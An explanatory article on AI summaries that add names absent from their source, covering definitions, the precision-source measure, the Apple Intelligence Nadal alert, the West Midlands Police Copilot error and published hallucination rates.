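# Names in AI summaries that the source never mentions

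## What does it mean for a summary to add a name?

AI summaries sometimes add a name, meaning that they mention a person, organisation, place or event that appears nowhere in the source text. Researchers mostly call this error entity hallucination, a term that Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021) define in the same way in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*. In one of their examples, the source was a news article about a coffee study with people in Italy and the Netherlands. The model's summary compared those people with coffee drinkers in the UK, which did not appear in the article.

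An invented example makes the parts of the problem easier to see. Take this short post:

> Leeds City Council voted on Tuesday to delay the bus-lane scheme. Councillor Amina Shah said residents had not been consulted.

A model that has to summarise it in one line returns:

> Leeds United delays bus-lane scheme after Amina Shah objects.

Leeds United is a football club and has nothing to do with the post. A second version of the mistake names Arsenal, a London club: "Arsenal delays bus-lane scheme after Amina Shah objects." Both summaries are wrong in the same way, but only Leeds United shares a word with the post. That difference matters for explaining the error and for catching it.

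### How a model writes a summary

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, while a word like "of" gets very little.

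To produce a summary, software runs this prediction in a loop. It joins the user's request to the post, splits the combined text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. A neural network uses these numbers to calculate a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, which may be the most likely token or a somewhat less likely one, depending on a setting called temperature. It then adds the token to the end of the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps until the network produces a special token that ends the response.

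Suppose the first token of the summary is "Leeds". With made-up numbers, "City" might get a probability of 0.93, because the post contains "Leeds City Council", and "United" 0.04, because it often follows "Leeds" in the model's training text. On most runs the summary is right. On a few, the software draws "United", and the network then has to continue from "Leeds United", because nothing in the loop removes a word once it is drawn. "Arsenal" can't appear this way, since no word in the post is often followed by it.

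As a formula, the probability of a summary with tokens w₁ to wₙ, given a source s, is

P(w₁, …, wₙ | s) = P(w₁ | s) × P(w₂ | s, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | s, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

Every factor depends on the source s and the words already written, which appear to the right of the bar. Training affects P itself, through the millions or billions of numbers (the weights) that make up the network. The Leeds post is twenty words long and large models can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a wrong name in the post's summary cannot be due to the source dropping out of the input.

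*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) estimates how much the source contributes to a name by blanking the name out of a finished summary and having two models fill the gap. The first model works without the source, and the probability it gives the original name is the "prior". The second has the source as part of its input, and the probability it gives the same name is the "posterior". On summaries of BBC articles, the posterior averaged 0.763 for names that the source supported, 0.599 for names that were true but that a reader could not infer from the source, and only 0.133 for names that were neither supported by the source nor true.

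### What training leaves in the model

Most of a model's general knowledge comes from pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. The model processes billions of tokens of text, much of it from the web, and predicts each token from the ones before it. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the model gains knowledge of the world as a by-product of learning to predict words. It develops habits in the same way, such as following "Leeds" with "United".

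Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a narrower set of examples. For today's assistants, it begins with tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses, including requests for summaries. Later stages reward responses that people prefer or that software can check. Around 2020, when much of the detailed work on added names began, a summariser was usually a smaller model that researchers had fine-tuned only for summarising, using articles paired with human-written summaries.

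Such a human-written summary is called a reference summary. Researchers use reference summaries to train models and to score them, by comparing a model's summary with the human one. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) used XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles that recurs throughout this literature. The reference summary for each article is a single introductory sentence by the journalist who wrote it.

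Not every summariser can add a name. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, distinguish extractive systems, which select and order sentences from the source, from abstractive systems, which rephrase it. A system that only copies cannot add Arsenal. The loop described above is abstractive because it can choose from its whole vocabulary at every step.

### What counts as a name

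A named entity is, roughly, anything that has a proper name. Named-entity recognition is the task of finding such names in a text and labelling each by type. Jurafsky and Martin give the usual types as person, location, organisation and geo-political entity (such as a country or state). Sports teams count as organisations, so a recogniser would normally give Leeds United and Leeds City Council the same label, and a reader could not tell from the label alone that a summary had swapped one for the other.

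The same name can also refer to different types of entity. The textbook's example is "Washington", which may be a person, a team, a city or a government. Similarly, "Leeds" means the council in "Leeds delays bus-lane scheme", but usually means the club on the sports pages.

Papers follow different conventions on whether dates and numbers count as names. Nan and colleagues left out dates, times and numerals, because the same date can be written in many ways and is hard to match. Cao and colleagues included dates and numbers. If the Leeds summary had kept the word "Tuesday", it would contain two names by Nan's count and three by Cao's, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

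### Added or misplaced, true or false

A summary adds a name when it includes one that the source does not mention. It can also misplace a name from the source by giving it the wrong role, as in "Amina Shah delays bus-lane scheme after Leeds City Council objects." Every name in that sentence comes from the post, but the sentence is false. Nan and colleagues judged such errors much harder to identify and considered only names missing from the source.

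The two kinds of name fall under two terms from Maynez and colleagues, who looked at all the content in a summary, not just names. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material that is in the source. Examples are the sentence about Shah delaying the scheme and "Councillor says residents were consulted", which contains no name. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that nobody could infer from the source, such as Arsenal. Paraphrases and fair inferences are neither, so a summary can use "objects" to describe Shah's complaint.

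Leeds United is an awkward case because half of the name is in the post. Maynez and colleagues classed "Nigel" as extrinsic in a summary that turned the London mayoral candidate Zac Goldsmith into Nigel Goldsmith, and by that reasoning "United" is extrinsic too. Cao and colleagues, however, used the label intrinsic for a summary that placed the collapse of a power station at "Swansea Bay Power Station", because the article mentioned Swansea as the home of a man who died in the collapse. Judging whole names instead of single words removes the disagreement. The post mentions a council and no club, so Leeds United is an added name.

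A summary is faithful if the source supports it and factual if it is true of the world, and it can be one without the other. The Arsenal summary is neither faithful nor factual. If the Leeds post is accurate, "Leeds City Council delays bus-lane scheme" is both. "Leeds City Council in West Yorkshire delays bus-lane scheme" is factual, since Leeds is in West Yorkshire, but not faithful, since the post does not give the county. If the vote took place on Wednesday and the post has the day wrong, a summary that repeats "Tuesday" is faithful but not factual.

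Cao and colleagues found a real example similar to the West Yorkshire sentence. An article described a chameleon that a dog walker had found at Marl Park, and the summary said the park was in Cardiff. That was correct, but the article didn't mention Cardiff. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, in which a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. A model is asked where the document says the games took place, and it answers Paris. The games were in Paris, but the answer is still a hallucination because the question was about the document.

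*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to summaries, counting anything the source does not entail as hallucinated, even if it is correct. (One text entails another if the truth of the first makes the second true.) Not everyone agrees that a true added name is an error. The everyday sense of "hallucinate" also differs from this rule. Jurafsky and Martin use the word for text that is factually incorrect, especially where a model invents people or facts, so West Yorkshire would not be a hallucination by their usage.

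An added name can also fit its context well or badly. Arsenal is off the subject, and a reader of local politics would probably notice it. A summary could instead say "Leeds City Council delays bus-lane scheme after Councillor Joan Pell objects". Pell is fictitious, like Shah, but the post doesn't mention her. Nothing in the sentence looks wrong, because a councillor is the sort of person who would object to a bus lane. This second mistake is arguably worse, since it attributes the objection to the wrong politician and only someone who checks the post will notice.

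Recent papers do not always use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" with the meanings given above. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the definition of hallucination shifted as models moved from specific tasks to open-ended generation, where there is often no source to check against. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses the older meanings in its examples, where the source article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved an Ebola vaccine. A summary in which the agency rejects the vaccine contains an intrinsic hallucination, and one in which China starts testing a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one.

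Bang and colleagues define intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations differently. They call content intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the input, even if the input merely fails to support it, and extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data. Under these definitions, the added name "Arsenal" becomes an intrinsic hallucination. The distinction is not entirely clear, because their definition of "extrinsic" keeps the old condition that the input neither supports nor refutes the content, which is also true of "Arsenal".

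The choice of definition can change a result. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 hallucinated statements from summaries by the better models in their test, which were of the GPT-4 generation. In the older sense, 83 were intrinsic and 17 extrinsic. Under the definition in *HalluLens*, all 100 would be intrinsic, because the input supports none of them. The older sense is more useful for studying added names, because it distinguishes an added name, such as Arsenal, from a misplaced one, such as Amina Shah.

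### Precision-source

Nan and colleagues also proposed a simple measure. Precision-source is the share of the names in a summary that one can find in the source:

precision-source = N(h ∩ s) / N(h)

Here h is the model's summary, s is the source, N(h) is the number of names in the summary, and N(h ∩ s) is the number of those names that have a match in the source. The Leeds summary contains two names, Leeds United and Amina Shah. With exact matching, where the full name has to appear in the post, only Amina Shah is found. Precision-source is 1/2, or 50%. (Nan and colleagues themselves used a looser rule, under which the shared word "Leeds" would be enough for a match.) The same calculation for the other summaries, again supposing that the post is accurate, gives:

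| Summary of the Leeds post | Names found / names in summary | Precision-source | Faithful? | Factual? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds City Council delays bus-lane scheme | 1/1 | 100% | yes | yes |
| Leeds United delays bus-lane scheme after Amina Shah objects | 1/2 | 50% | no | no |
| Arsenal delays bus-lane scheme after Amina Shah objects | 1/2 | 50% | no | no |
| Leeds City Council delays bus-lane scheme after Councillor Joan Pell objects | 1/2 | 50% | no | no |
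| Leeds City Council in West Yorkshire delays bus-lane scheme | 1/2 | 50% | no | yes |
| Amina Shah delays bus-lane scheme after Leeds City Council objects | 2/2 | 100% | no | no |

Precision-source measures only added names. The harmless county therefore lowers the score as much as the football club does, and the summary with both names in the wrong roles gets a perfect score.

It also doesn't count names that a summary leaves out. To measure those, Nan and colleagues compared the model's names with those in the reference summary. Precision-target is the share of the model's names that are also in the reference, and recall-target is the share of the reference's names that the model reproduced. If the reference were "Leeds City Council delays bus-lane scheme", the Leeds United summary would score 0 of 2 on precision-target and 0 of 1 on recall-target. The name Amina Shah counts against the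 model here because the human writer left it out, even though it is in the post and in its proper role. Comparing names with the source is therefore the better way to check for added names.

Precision-source is a share of names, so it doesn't show how many summaries contain an added name. If ten summaries each have ten names, and one name in each is added, precision-source is 90% even though all ten summaries contain an error.

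## Which cases have reached the public?

The best-known case is a notification that some BBC Sport app users received on their iPhones on 3 January 2025. It read, in part, "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay". Nadal is Spanish and had made no such announcement. According to the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*, the line appeared to come from a story about João Lucas Reis da Silva, a Brazilian player who is gay.

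### The Nadal notification

Those words were generated by Apple Intelligence, not written by the BBC. Apple's set of AI features had reached the UK in December 2024, and one of them uses a language model to shorten a user's missed alerts and combine them into a single message. The other half of this message, about a darts final between Luke Littler and Michael van Gerwen, was correct.

According to heise's *AI summaries reactivated*, the model received only the short text of the notifications, not the article, and could not look inside the app or follow a link. Willison (2024), in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, understood that the summaries came from Apple's own three-billion-parameter model, running on the phone.

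The BBC's *How Instagram post led to a trailblazing gay ATP player* is still useful as evidence. It mentions several tennis players besides Reis da Silva, including Billie Jean King, Martina Navratilova and Thiago Monteiro, but not Nadal, so whoever wrote the alert had no obvious reason to mention him.

The BBC printed the original alerts behind a false summary about Littler, but not the one behind the Nadal line, and the wording of that alert is not public. It probably contained more than the article's headline, because the summary included the word "Brazilian" and the headline gives neither the player's name nor his nationality. If the alert named Reis da Silva, the model replaced his name with Nadal's; if it mentioned only a Brazilian tennis player, the model added a name where there was none. Either way, the source didn't mention Nadal unless his name was in another alert in the same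 bundle, which seems unlikely because the message covered only the darts and the tennis.

Pearl (2026), in *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News*, counts "Brazilian" as a further mistake about Nadal. If the story was the one about Reis da Silva, though, "Brazilian" is a word that the model got right, and the name is what went wrong. Putting the right name back would make the sentence nearly true. (Only nearly, because Reis da Silva told the BBC that he had come out to family, friends and other players about five years earlier.)

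Apple had not commented when the BBC published its report on 3 January. In statements later that month, it described changes to the feature but did not explain how Nadal's name had got into a summary.

### False alerts about people who were in the source

Press coverage usually lists the Nadal notification with other false alerts from the same feature. In most of those, the source did mention the person, but the model changed what had happened or who had done it.

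Ken Schwencke, an editor at ProPublica, spotted an early example in November 2024. Apple's software had combined three New York Times headlines into a summary that falsely reported the arrest of Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The original headline was about an International Criminal Court warrant for his arrest, according to Silicon UK's *Journalism Group Calls On Apple To Remove AI Feature*. In December, another summary falsely reported that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. The BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* shows that summary beside an accurate BBC notification. Sky News (2025) collected more examples with their original headlines.

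| Person | What the source said | What the summary said | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Netanyahu | A court had issued a warrant for his arrest | He had been arrested | Silicon UK |
| Luigi Mangione | The suspect in a shooting had an angry outburst outside court | "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" | BBC |
| Luke Littler | He had won his semi-final | "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship" | BBC |
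| Keir Starmer | "Blow to Starmer as supermarket giant backs farmers over inheritance tax raid" | "Starmer backs farmers over inheritance tax raid" | Sky News |
| Gisèle Pelicot | She said why she had gone to court, after convictions in the mass rape trial | She "defended her convictions" | Sky News |

Starmer, the British prime minister, is a misplaced name in the strict sense, because the model put him in the supermarket's role. Similarly, the Pelicot summary attributed the convictions of the men who raped her to Pelicot, the victim in the trial. The Netanyahu and Littler summaries named the right person but reported a later development that had not happened.

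A program that looked up each person's name in the source would have passed all five of these summaries, but it would probably have stopped the Nadal one. Of the ten or so faulty alerts these reports describe, only the Nadal notification appears to contain an added name. The episode is therefore better evidence that a small model garbles headlines than that it adds names the source never mentions.

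### Suspension and return

The BBC complained to Apple in December 2024, after the Mangione alert. Apple replied on 6 January 2025, three days after the Nadal notification. It stressed that the feature was optional and still in beta (a trial version), and promised an update to make clearer which text was a machine summary. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, objected that a label "just transfers the responsibility to users".

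The errors continued in the meantime. According to Pearl, one summary of Washington Post alerts in mid-January stated that Pete Hegseth had been dismissed as US defence secretary and that the Senate had confirmed Pam Bondi and Marco Rubio to their posts, though it had not yet voted on either. On 16 January Apple announced that it would switch off summaries for news and entertainment apps, starting with the test version of its next system, iOS 18.3. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* called this a rare U-turn. Summaries for other apps remained but would appear in italics, and 9to5Mac, a site that covers Apple, noted that users could now turn them off for a single app from the lock screen.

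Apple brought news summaries back in test versions of iOS 26 in July 2025, although the BBC had asked it not to. They reached all users of the new system that September. Users could now choose which categories of app to include. Anyone who turned on summaries for news saw a warning in red text that they might contain errors, and a footer on each news summary named Apple Intelligence as its author.

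It is harder to tell whether the model itself improved. heise found that the test version still produced nonsense, such as "smell and age intelligence" in a summary of five news alerts. A month after the full release, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* reported no new controversies. Its writer used to notice about one wrong summary a week and could not remember any since the feature's return. That is one person's recollection, and he also noted that Apple had said little about what it changed.

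Pearl's August 2026 review of the affair lists no false news alerts after January 2025, and the red warning was still in place then. The errors reported in 2026 came from deliberate testing, chiefly AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases*, which found that Apple's on-device model filled gaps in ambiguous texts with stereotypes. Meanwhile, Apple was reportedly negotiating with publishers to use their news in its voice assistant, Siri.

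### The West Ham match

The second widely reported case also involves a name that should not have appeared, but the error did not come from summarising. On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa, a Birmingham football club, played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in the Europa League. Maccabi's supporters could not attend because the city's Safety Advisory Group, which includes the council, the police and other agencies, had decided to exclude them after West Midlands Police judged the match high-risk.

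The police gave the group a written intelligence report. The Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) records that Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, read this passage from it to MPs on 1 December: "The most recent match Maccabi played in the UK was against West Ham". The report dated the match to 9 November 2023. Mann told the MPs the two clubs had never played each other. West Ham, a London club, had beaten Olympiacos of Greece that day, and he thought Maccabi had been playing a Ukrainian team. He said Maccabi's last real match in Britain was against Chelsea, and that he had been there.

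The chief constable, Craig Guildford, accepted at the same hearing that the passage was wrong and blamed "social media scraping". When the MP Paul Kohler suggested that someone had done an AI search and put the result into the report, Guildford answered, "No, not at all." He appeared before the committee again on 6 January 2026 and, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, told MPs "We do not use AI" and said that an officer had "basically Googled" Maccabi's earlier matches.

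Guildford withdrew that account in a letter that became public on 14 January. The match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Radio Royal quotes his "profound apology" and his assurance that he had believed the earlier explanation and had not meant to mislead anyone. In a further letter the next day, Guildford (2026) said that he had learned of Copilot's role only on 9 January, and set out how the false match had travelled:

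- On 5 September 2025 the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK, and emailed the results to the silver commander, who was responsible for tactics.
- The silver commander noted the match in his plan for the operation.
- On 17 September the intelligence manager included it in a briefing to the first meeting led by the gold commander, who was in charge of strategy.
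- The match then appeared in the document for the Safety Advisory Group, dated 23 October.

On the day the admission became public, Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood said she no longer had confidence in Guildford (UnHerd, 2026), and he stepped down that month. The Home Affairs Committee published its own findings on 22 February. According to LBC, the MPs accused the force of "confirmation bias" and of failing to carry out "even basic due diligence". Harris (2026) adds in *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* that the committee had traced further inaccurate evidence to Copilot.

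Disciplinary questions were still open in August 2026. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints against the police, announced that it was looking into the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a member of staff. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC said its notices did not necessarily mean disciplinary proceedings would follow.

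Accounts differ on whether an invented football match got the fans banned. The OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, comes close to saying that it did. The IOPC describes the written report as having underpinned the ban. But by Guildford's account, the advisory group had reached its decision by the evening of 16 October, a week before the date on that report. The report was meant to record what officers had already told the group orally, and the public evidence does not establish whether they had mentioned West Ham. heise's *England* found no indication that the false match caused the ban, and Guildford told MPs that it had made no material difference.

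Copilot was answering a question here, not summarizing a text someone had supplied. It may have drawn on web pages, but nobody can compare its answer with a source without the prompt and those pages. The match in its answer was therefore a factual error, not an "added name" in the sense used for summaries.

The case is still relevant to summaries because the error spread from an email into a plan, a briefing and a formal report over nearly seven weeks. Nobody who handled the name is known to have questioned it, although a list of West Ham's results would have exposed the mistake. West Ham fitted the context because it is a well-known English club and had a match on the date given. In terms of the invented Leeds post example, West Ham is closer to Joan Pell, the councillor who was never mentioned, than to Arsenal.

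Mann also noticed that a police force that believed in the match would be expected to ask the Metropolitan Police, who cover most of London, how Maccabi's supporters had behaved there. Asking would have revealed that there was no match. When asked why nobody had done so, Guildford said he believed it was because the information was irrelevant. If so, the false detail survived partly because nobody intended to use it. Many of the names in a summary are also background details that a reader has little reason to look up.

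A report can pass several stages of approval without anyone checking it against the facts, as this case shows. It is only one badly checked report, so finding out how often careful readers miss a plausible name would take experiments on reviewers.

### Why there are so few public cases

Other AI scandals of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern different errors. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list in the trade publication Press Gazette, opens with a New York Times article that printed an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as a quotation from him. The article named the right person but misquoted him. Other cases on the list involve articles under the names of journalists who did not exist, but no model added those names while summarising a known text.

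To confirm that a summary added a name, someone has to compare it with its source, and the public seldom sees both. The BBC pointed out that most people's notification summaries are probably unique, because each phone combines a different set of alerts. An error therefore becomes public only if the user notices it, takes a screenshot and posts it. Apple has not disclosed how many error reports it received through the phone's reporting button.

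Fame also affects which errors people notice. Millions of people know that Nadal is not Brazilian. If the model had named another little-known Brazilian player instead, the summary would have been just as wrong about Reis da Silva, but probably very few readers would have noticed.

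## How often do models add names?

Measuring how often models add names requires checking a fixed set of summaries against their sources. Public cases can't provide a rate because nobody counts the summaries that were right. In one of the most detailed counts, from 2021, about three in ten of the names, dates and numbers in a model's one-sentence news summaries had no support in the article, though roughly half of those were true. Published rates for newer models are often much lower, but they usually cover every kind of unsupported content without counting names separately.

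### The first large counts

Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from XSum, the BBC collection, and took summaries of each from four systems. Three trained annotators compared every summary with its article and marked any words the article did not support. They also checked the journalists' summaries. The table gives the share of summaries with at least one word that all three annotators marked.

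| Who wrote the summary | Any unsupported content | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen, a recurrent network that can copy words from the article | 75.3% | 63.3% | 19.9% |
| TConvS2S, a convolutional network | 78.5% | 71.5% | 17.7% |
| TranS2S, a Transformer without pre-training | 79.3% | 68.1% | 19.1% |
| BertS2S, a Transformer with pre-training | 73.1% | 64.1% | 16.9% |
| BBC journalists | 76.9% | 73.1% | 7.4% |

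The Transformer is the network design behind today's language models. A summary can contain both kinds of error, so the last two columns add up to more than the first. The journalists did no better than the machines because they wrote their sentences as introductions, which often give facts that the rest of the article does not repeat.

One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. PtGen's summary began "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London". The article mentioned UKIP, a rival party, only because Goldsmith hoped to attract its supporters. Another system wrote of "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin's bid to become Labour's candidate". If names are judged whole, Nigel Goldsmith and Zac Goldwin are both added names. TranS2S made a different mistake, calling Sadiq Khan, Labour's candidate, a former mayor. Only BertS2S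 produced a short and correct sentence.

The percentages in the table exclude the Goldwin summary. It came from a fifth system, a fine-tuned version of an early GPT model, which Maynez and colleagues left out of the human rating because it had scored badly on automatic measures.

The annotators also looked up whether the unsupported summaries were true. Maynez and colleagues concluded that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. In their full results, about 3% of PtGen's summaries with extrinsic content were true, compared with about 10% of BertS2S's. The test was strict, because a summary sentence passed only if the annotators found evidence for everything in it. A correct added name therefore counted as wrong if the sentence contained some other mistake.

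Cao and colleagues judged each name separately and got very different results. They extracted 2,838 names, dates and numbers from 800 summaries that BART, then a leading summariser, produced from XSum articles. Two of the researchers and three graduate students checked each one against the article, and searched online for those the article did not support.

| Label | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
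| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Unsupported and false | 421 | 14.8% |
| In the article but misrepresented | 55 | 1.9% |

The summaries contained 862 unsupported items, slightly more than one per summary. Just over half of these items were true, and the false ones came to about one for every two summaries. In one example, the article referred only to "Mr Juncker" and the summary correctly called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The share of true items might be an underestimate, because the annotators labelled an item false if they could find nothing about it online.

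Added items also outnumbered misrepresented ones by almost sixteen to one. That ratio is specific to BART and XSum. In Ravichander's sample from newer models, only 17% of the hallucinated statements were extrinsic, meaning added rather than misrepresented.

### Rates for newer models

Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* tracks how often different language models put unsupported content into summaries. Vectara sells software that detects such content, and it uses its own detector to score the summaries. Each summary gets a score from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. A model's published rate is the share of its summaries counted as hallucinated. Articles that a model declines to summarise do not count towards its rate.

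In August 2025 the best models on the leaderboard had rates of 0.6% to 1.1%. These scores were too close to distinguish the models, and later that year Vectara replaced the test. The new test uses more than 7,700 articles, up from 1,000. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens, and they cover fields such as law, medicine and finance. Vectara classes about half of them as high-complexity, such as a passage from an electronic device's reference manual.

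The rates rose sharply because the articles were harder to summarise, not because the models had become worse. Leading models' rates had been around 1%. On the harder articles, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10% and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. The companies have since released newer models, so even these figures describe an earlier generation.

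In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (June 2026) compared human summaries with those of more recent models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models), using five collections of texts. They broke each summary into single claims and checked these against outside sources with four automatic methods. The human summaries scored higher under all four, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average, where 1 is a perfect score. Human raters also judged the human summaries more faithful.

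These results show how much a summary's score depends on whether true additions count against it, but they do not give a rate of added names. On a collection of science news, where the instructions invited writers to explain technical terms, the human summaries scored below the models' average when only the source counted as evidence. Their scores recovered when outside sources counted too. Liu and colleagues argue that people more often add outside information on purpose, to give context, while models more often make it up.

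Companies also publish hallucination rates when they release a model. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) used archived copies of the launch page for GPT-6 Astra to show that its reported rate fell from 4.2% to 2% within hours, while the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the page would show its "best estimate of available model performance". A rate that can halve within hours without any change to the model is a weak basis for comparing products, and it cannot be compared with Vectara's unless the task and scoring are the same.

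Published error rates for AI models often come from tasks other than summarizing. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart covering GPT-5 and earlier models, reports results from tests of open-ended factual writing. One of them, FActScore, checks biographies claim by claim against Wikipedia, and the seven models in the chart have hallucination rates from 3.7% to 37.7% on it. The models had to write from memory, so a wrong name there is a factual error, like Copilot's West Ham match. The October 2025 study of AI assistants by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union tested how they answered questions about the news.

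### Why a summary-level rate is not a rate of added names

A leaderboard's hallucination rate counts each hallucinated summary once, regardless of the type or number of errors in it. If a model summarises the invented Leeds post as "Arsenal delays bus-lane scheme", that counts as one hallucinated summary. So does "Leeds City Council approves bus-lane scheme", although its only name is correct. A summary that added three names, Arsenal, Joan Pell and West Yorkshire, would also count once.

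Much of the unsupported content in summaries does not involve names. In the 2020 study, the passages that annotators marked in machine summaries averaged between 6 and 8.5 words, much longer than most names. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) tested four language models on a related task, rewriting citizens' contributions to public consultations more clearly. In 72% of the errors, the models added analysis or conclusions that the citizen had not expressed, and they kept doing so even when told not to.

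Studies also define hallucination differently. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had annotators check 192 summaries of conversations between people and an AI assistant, all written by Llama 3.3 70B. They found at least one hallucination in 70.3% of the summaries, a much higher rate than any on Vectara's leaderboard. But their definition includes putting two turns of a conversation in the wrong order, attributing a remark to the wrong speaker, and changing the meaning of a phrase, which the paper illustrates with a summary that turns a steak and mushroom recipe into steak and tofu. Most individual error types occurred in about 15% to 30% of summaries.

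A summary-level error rate is useful mainly as an upper limit on how often models add names. If a checker catches every error and 10% of summaries fail, no more than 10% can contain an added name. The real share is probably much lower. If the split in Ravichander's sample also held for Vectara's articles, a 10% rate would mean that perhaps 2% of summaries had extrinsic content, and only some of that would be names. This is a guess, since the models and texts were different and Ravichander and colleagues counted statements rather than summaries.

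The ceiling also depends on the detector used to check the summaries. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had people label 660 summaries, mostly ones on which popular detectors disagreed. The detectors did little better than chance on these summaries. They would do better on ordinary summaries, which are easier to judge, but a leaderboard score is still a detector's estimate of the error rate.

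Tools with the same share of faulty outputs can make different numbers of errors. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three AI tools on questions about a supplied set of documents. Twelve of 40 answers contained a hallucination, and the faulty ones usually contained several: 4 on average for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT and Gemini had the same 40% rate of faulty answers.

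The ranking of two models can depend on whether extrinsic content is counted by summary or by word. In the 2020 study, PtGen did slightly better than BertS2S on the share of summaries with extrinsic content (63.3% against 64.1%) but clearly worse on the number of extrinsic words (12,075 against 9,302).

An overall error rate may be a poor substitute for a rate of added names, because Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, found little sign that the types of error rise and fall together. They scored summaries of 800 articles separately for names, relations (who did what to whom) and numbers. The correlation between the three scores averaged only 0.148, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It may be low partly because the programs that extracted the names, relations and numbers each made different mistakes.

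CHI scores names separately, but its results don't show how often current models add them. The machine summaries came from BART and T5-small, both older and fairly small models. The name score also rewards any name that appears in the reference summary, even if the source never mentions it. On XSum, where the journalists' sentences contain many facts that aren't in the source, a model could raise its score by adding the same names as the journalist.

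### What moves the rate

Longer summaries give a model more chances to go wrong. If each name has a probability p of being an added one, and the errors are independent, the probability that a summary with n names contains at least one added name is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 2%, a summary with three names has about a 6% chance of containing an added name, and one with twenty names has about a 33% chance. Precision-source would average 98% in both cases. Real errors tend to cluster, as they did in the answers from Gemini, so the true chance for long summaries would be lower than the formula gives.

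Vectara found higher rates for longer articles. Its instructions limit a summary to 20% of the article's length, so longer articles also allow longer summaries, and the published results do not separate the two effects. Position within a summary may also matter. In the conversation summaries that Ramnath and colleagues studied, outside information appeared mostly towards the end.

Larger models usually do better than smaller ones from the same family, though the evidence is thin. Annotators for Bao and colleagues found clear and unwelcome hallucinations in 47.5% of the summaries by Llama 3.1 70B and 54.1% of those by Llama 3.1 8B. With doubtful cases included, the rates were 55.7% and 70.5%. These rates are high because of how the researchers chose the summaries. Size is a poor guide when comparing models from different families. Flash-Lite, one of Google's lightweight models, did best on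 Vectara's new test, ahead of several large reasoning models. The instructions for that test forbid any inference, which might put models that reason at length at a disadvantage, but the rates alone cannot establish the cause.

The type of text affects which errors are possible. News articles name many people, places and organisations, so a summary has many chances to get a name wrong. In the conversations in the *DIAL-SUMMER* study, the speakers were labelled only "Human" and "Assistant", and a typical error was to attribute a remark to the wrong one. In a summary of a meeting with ten named participants, the same error would attach the wrong person's name to a remark.

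Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, had Llama 3.2 summarise 80 bug reports. They found invented content in 12.3% of cases and missing information in 47.9%. The abstract gives these as shares of summaries, but the main text counts segments of summaries, which makes low rates easier to achieve. The researchers instructed the model not to invent anything. They also set the temperature to zero, so the model always picked the most likely token and the invented content was not an unlucky draw like "United" after "Leeds".

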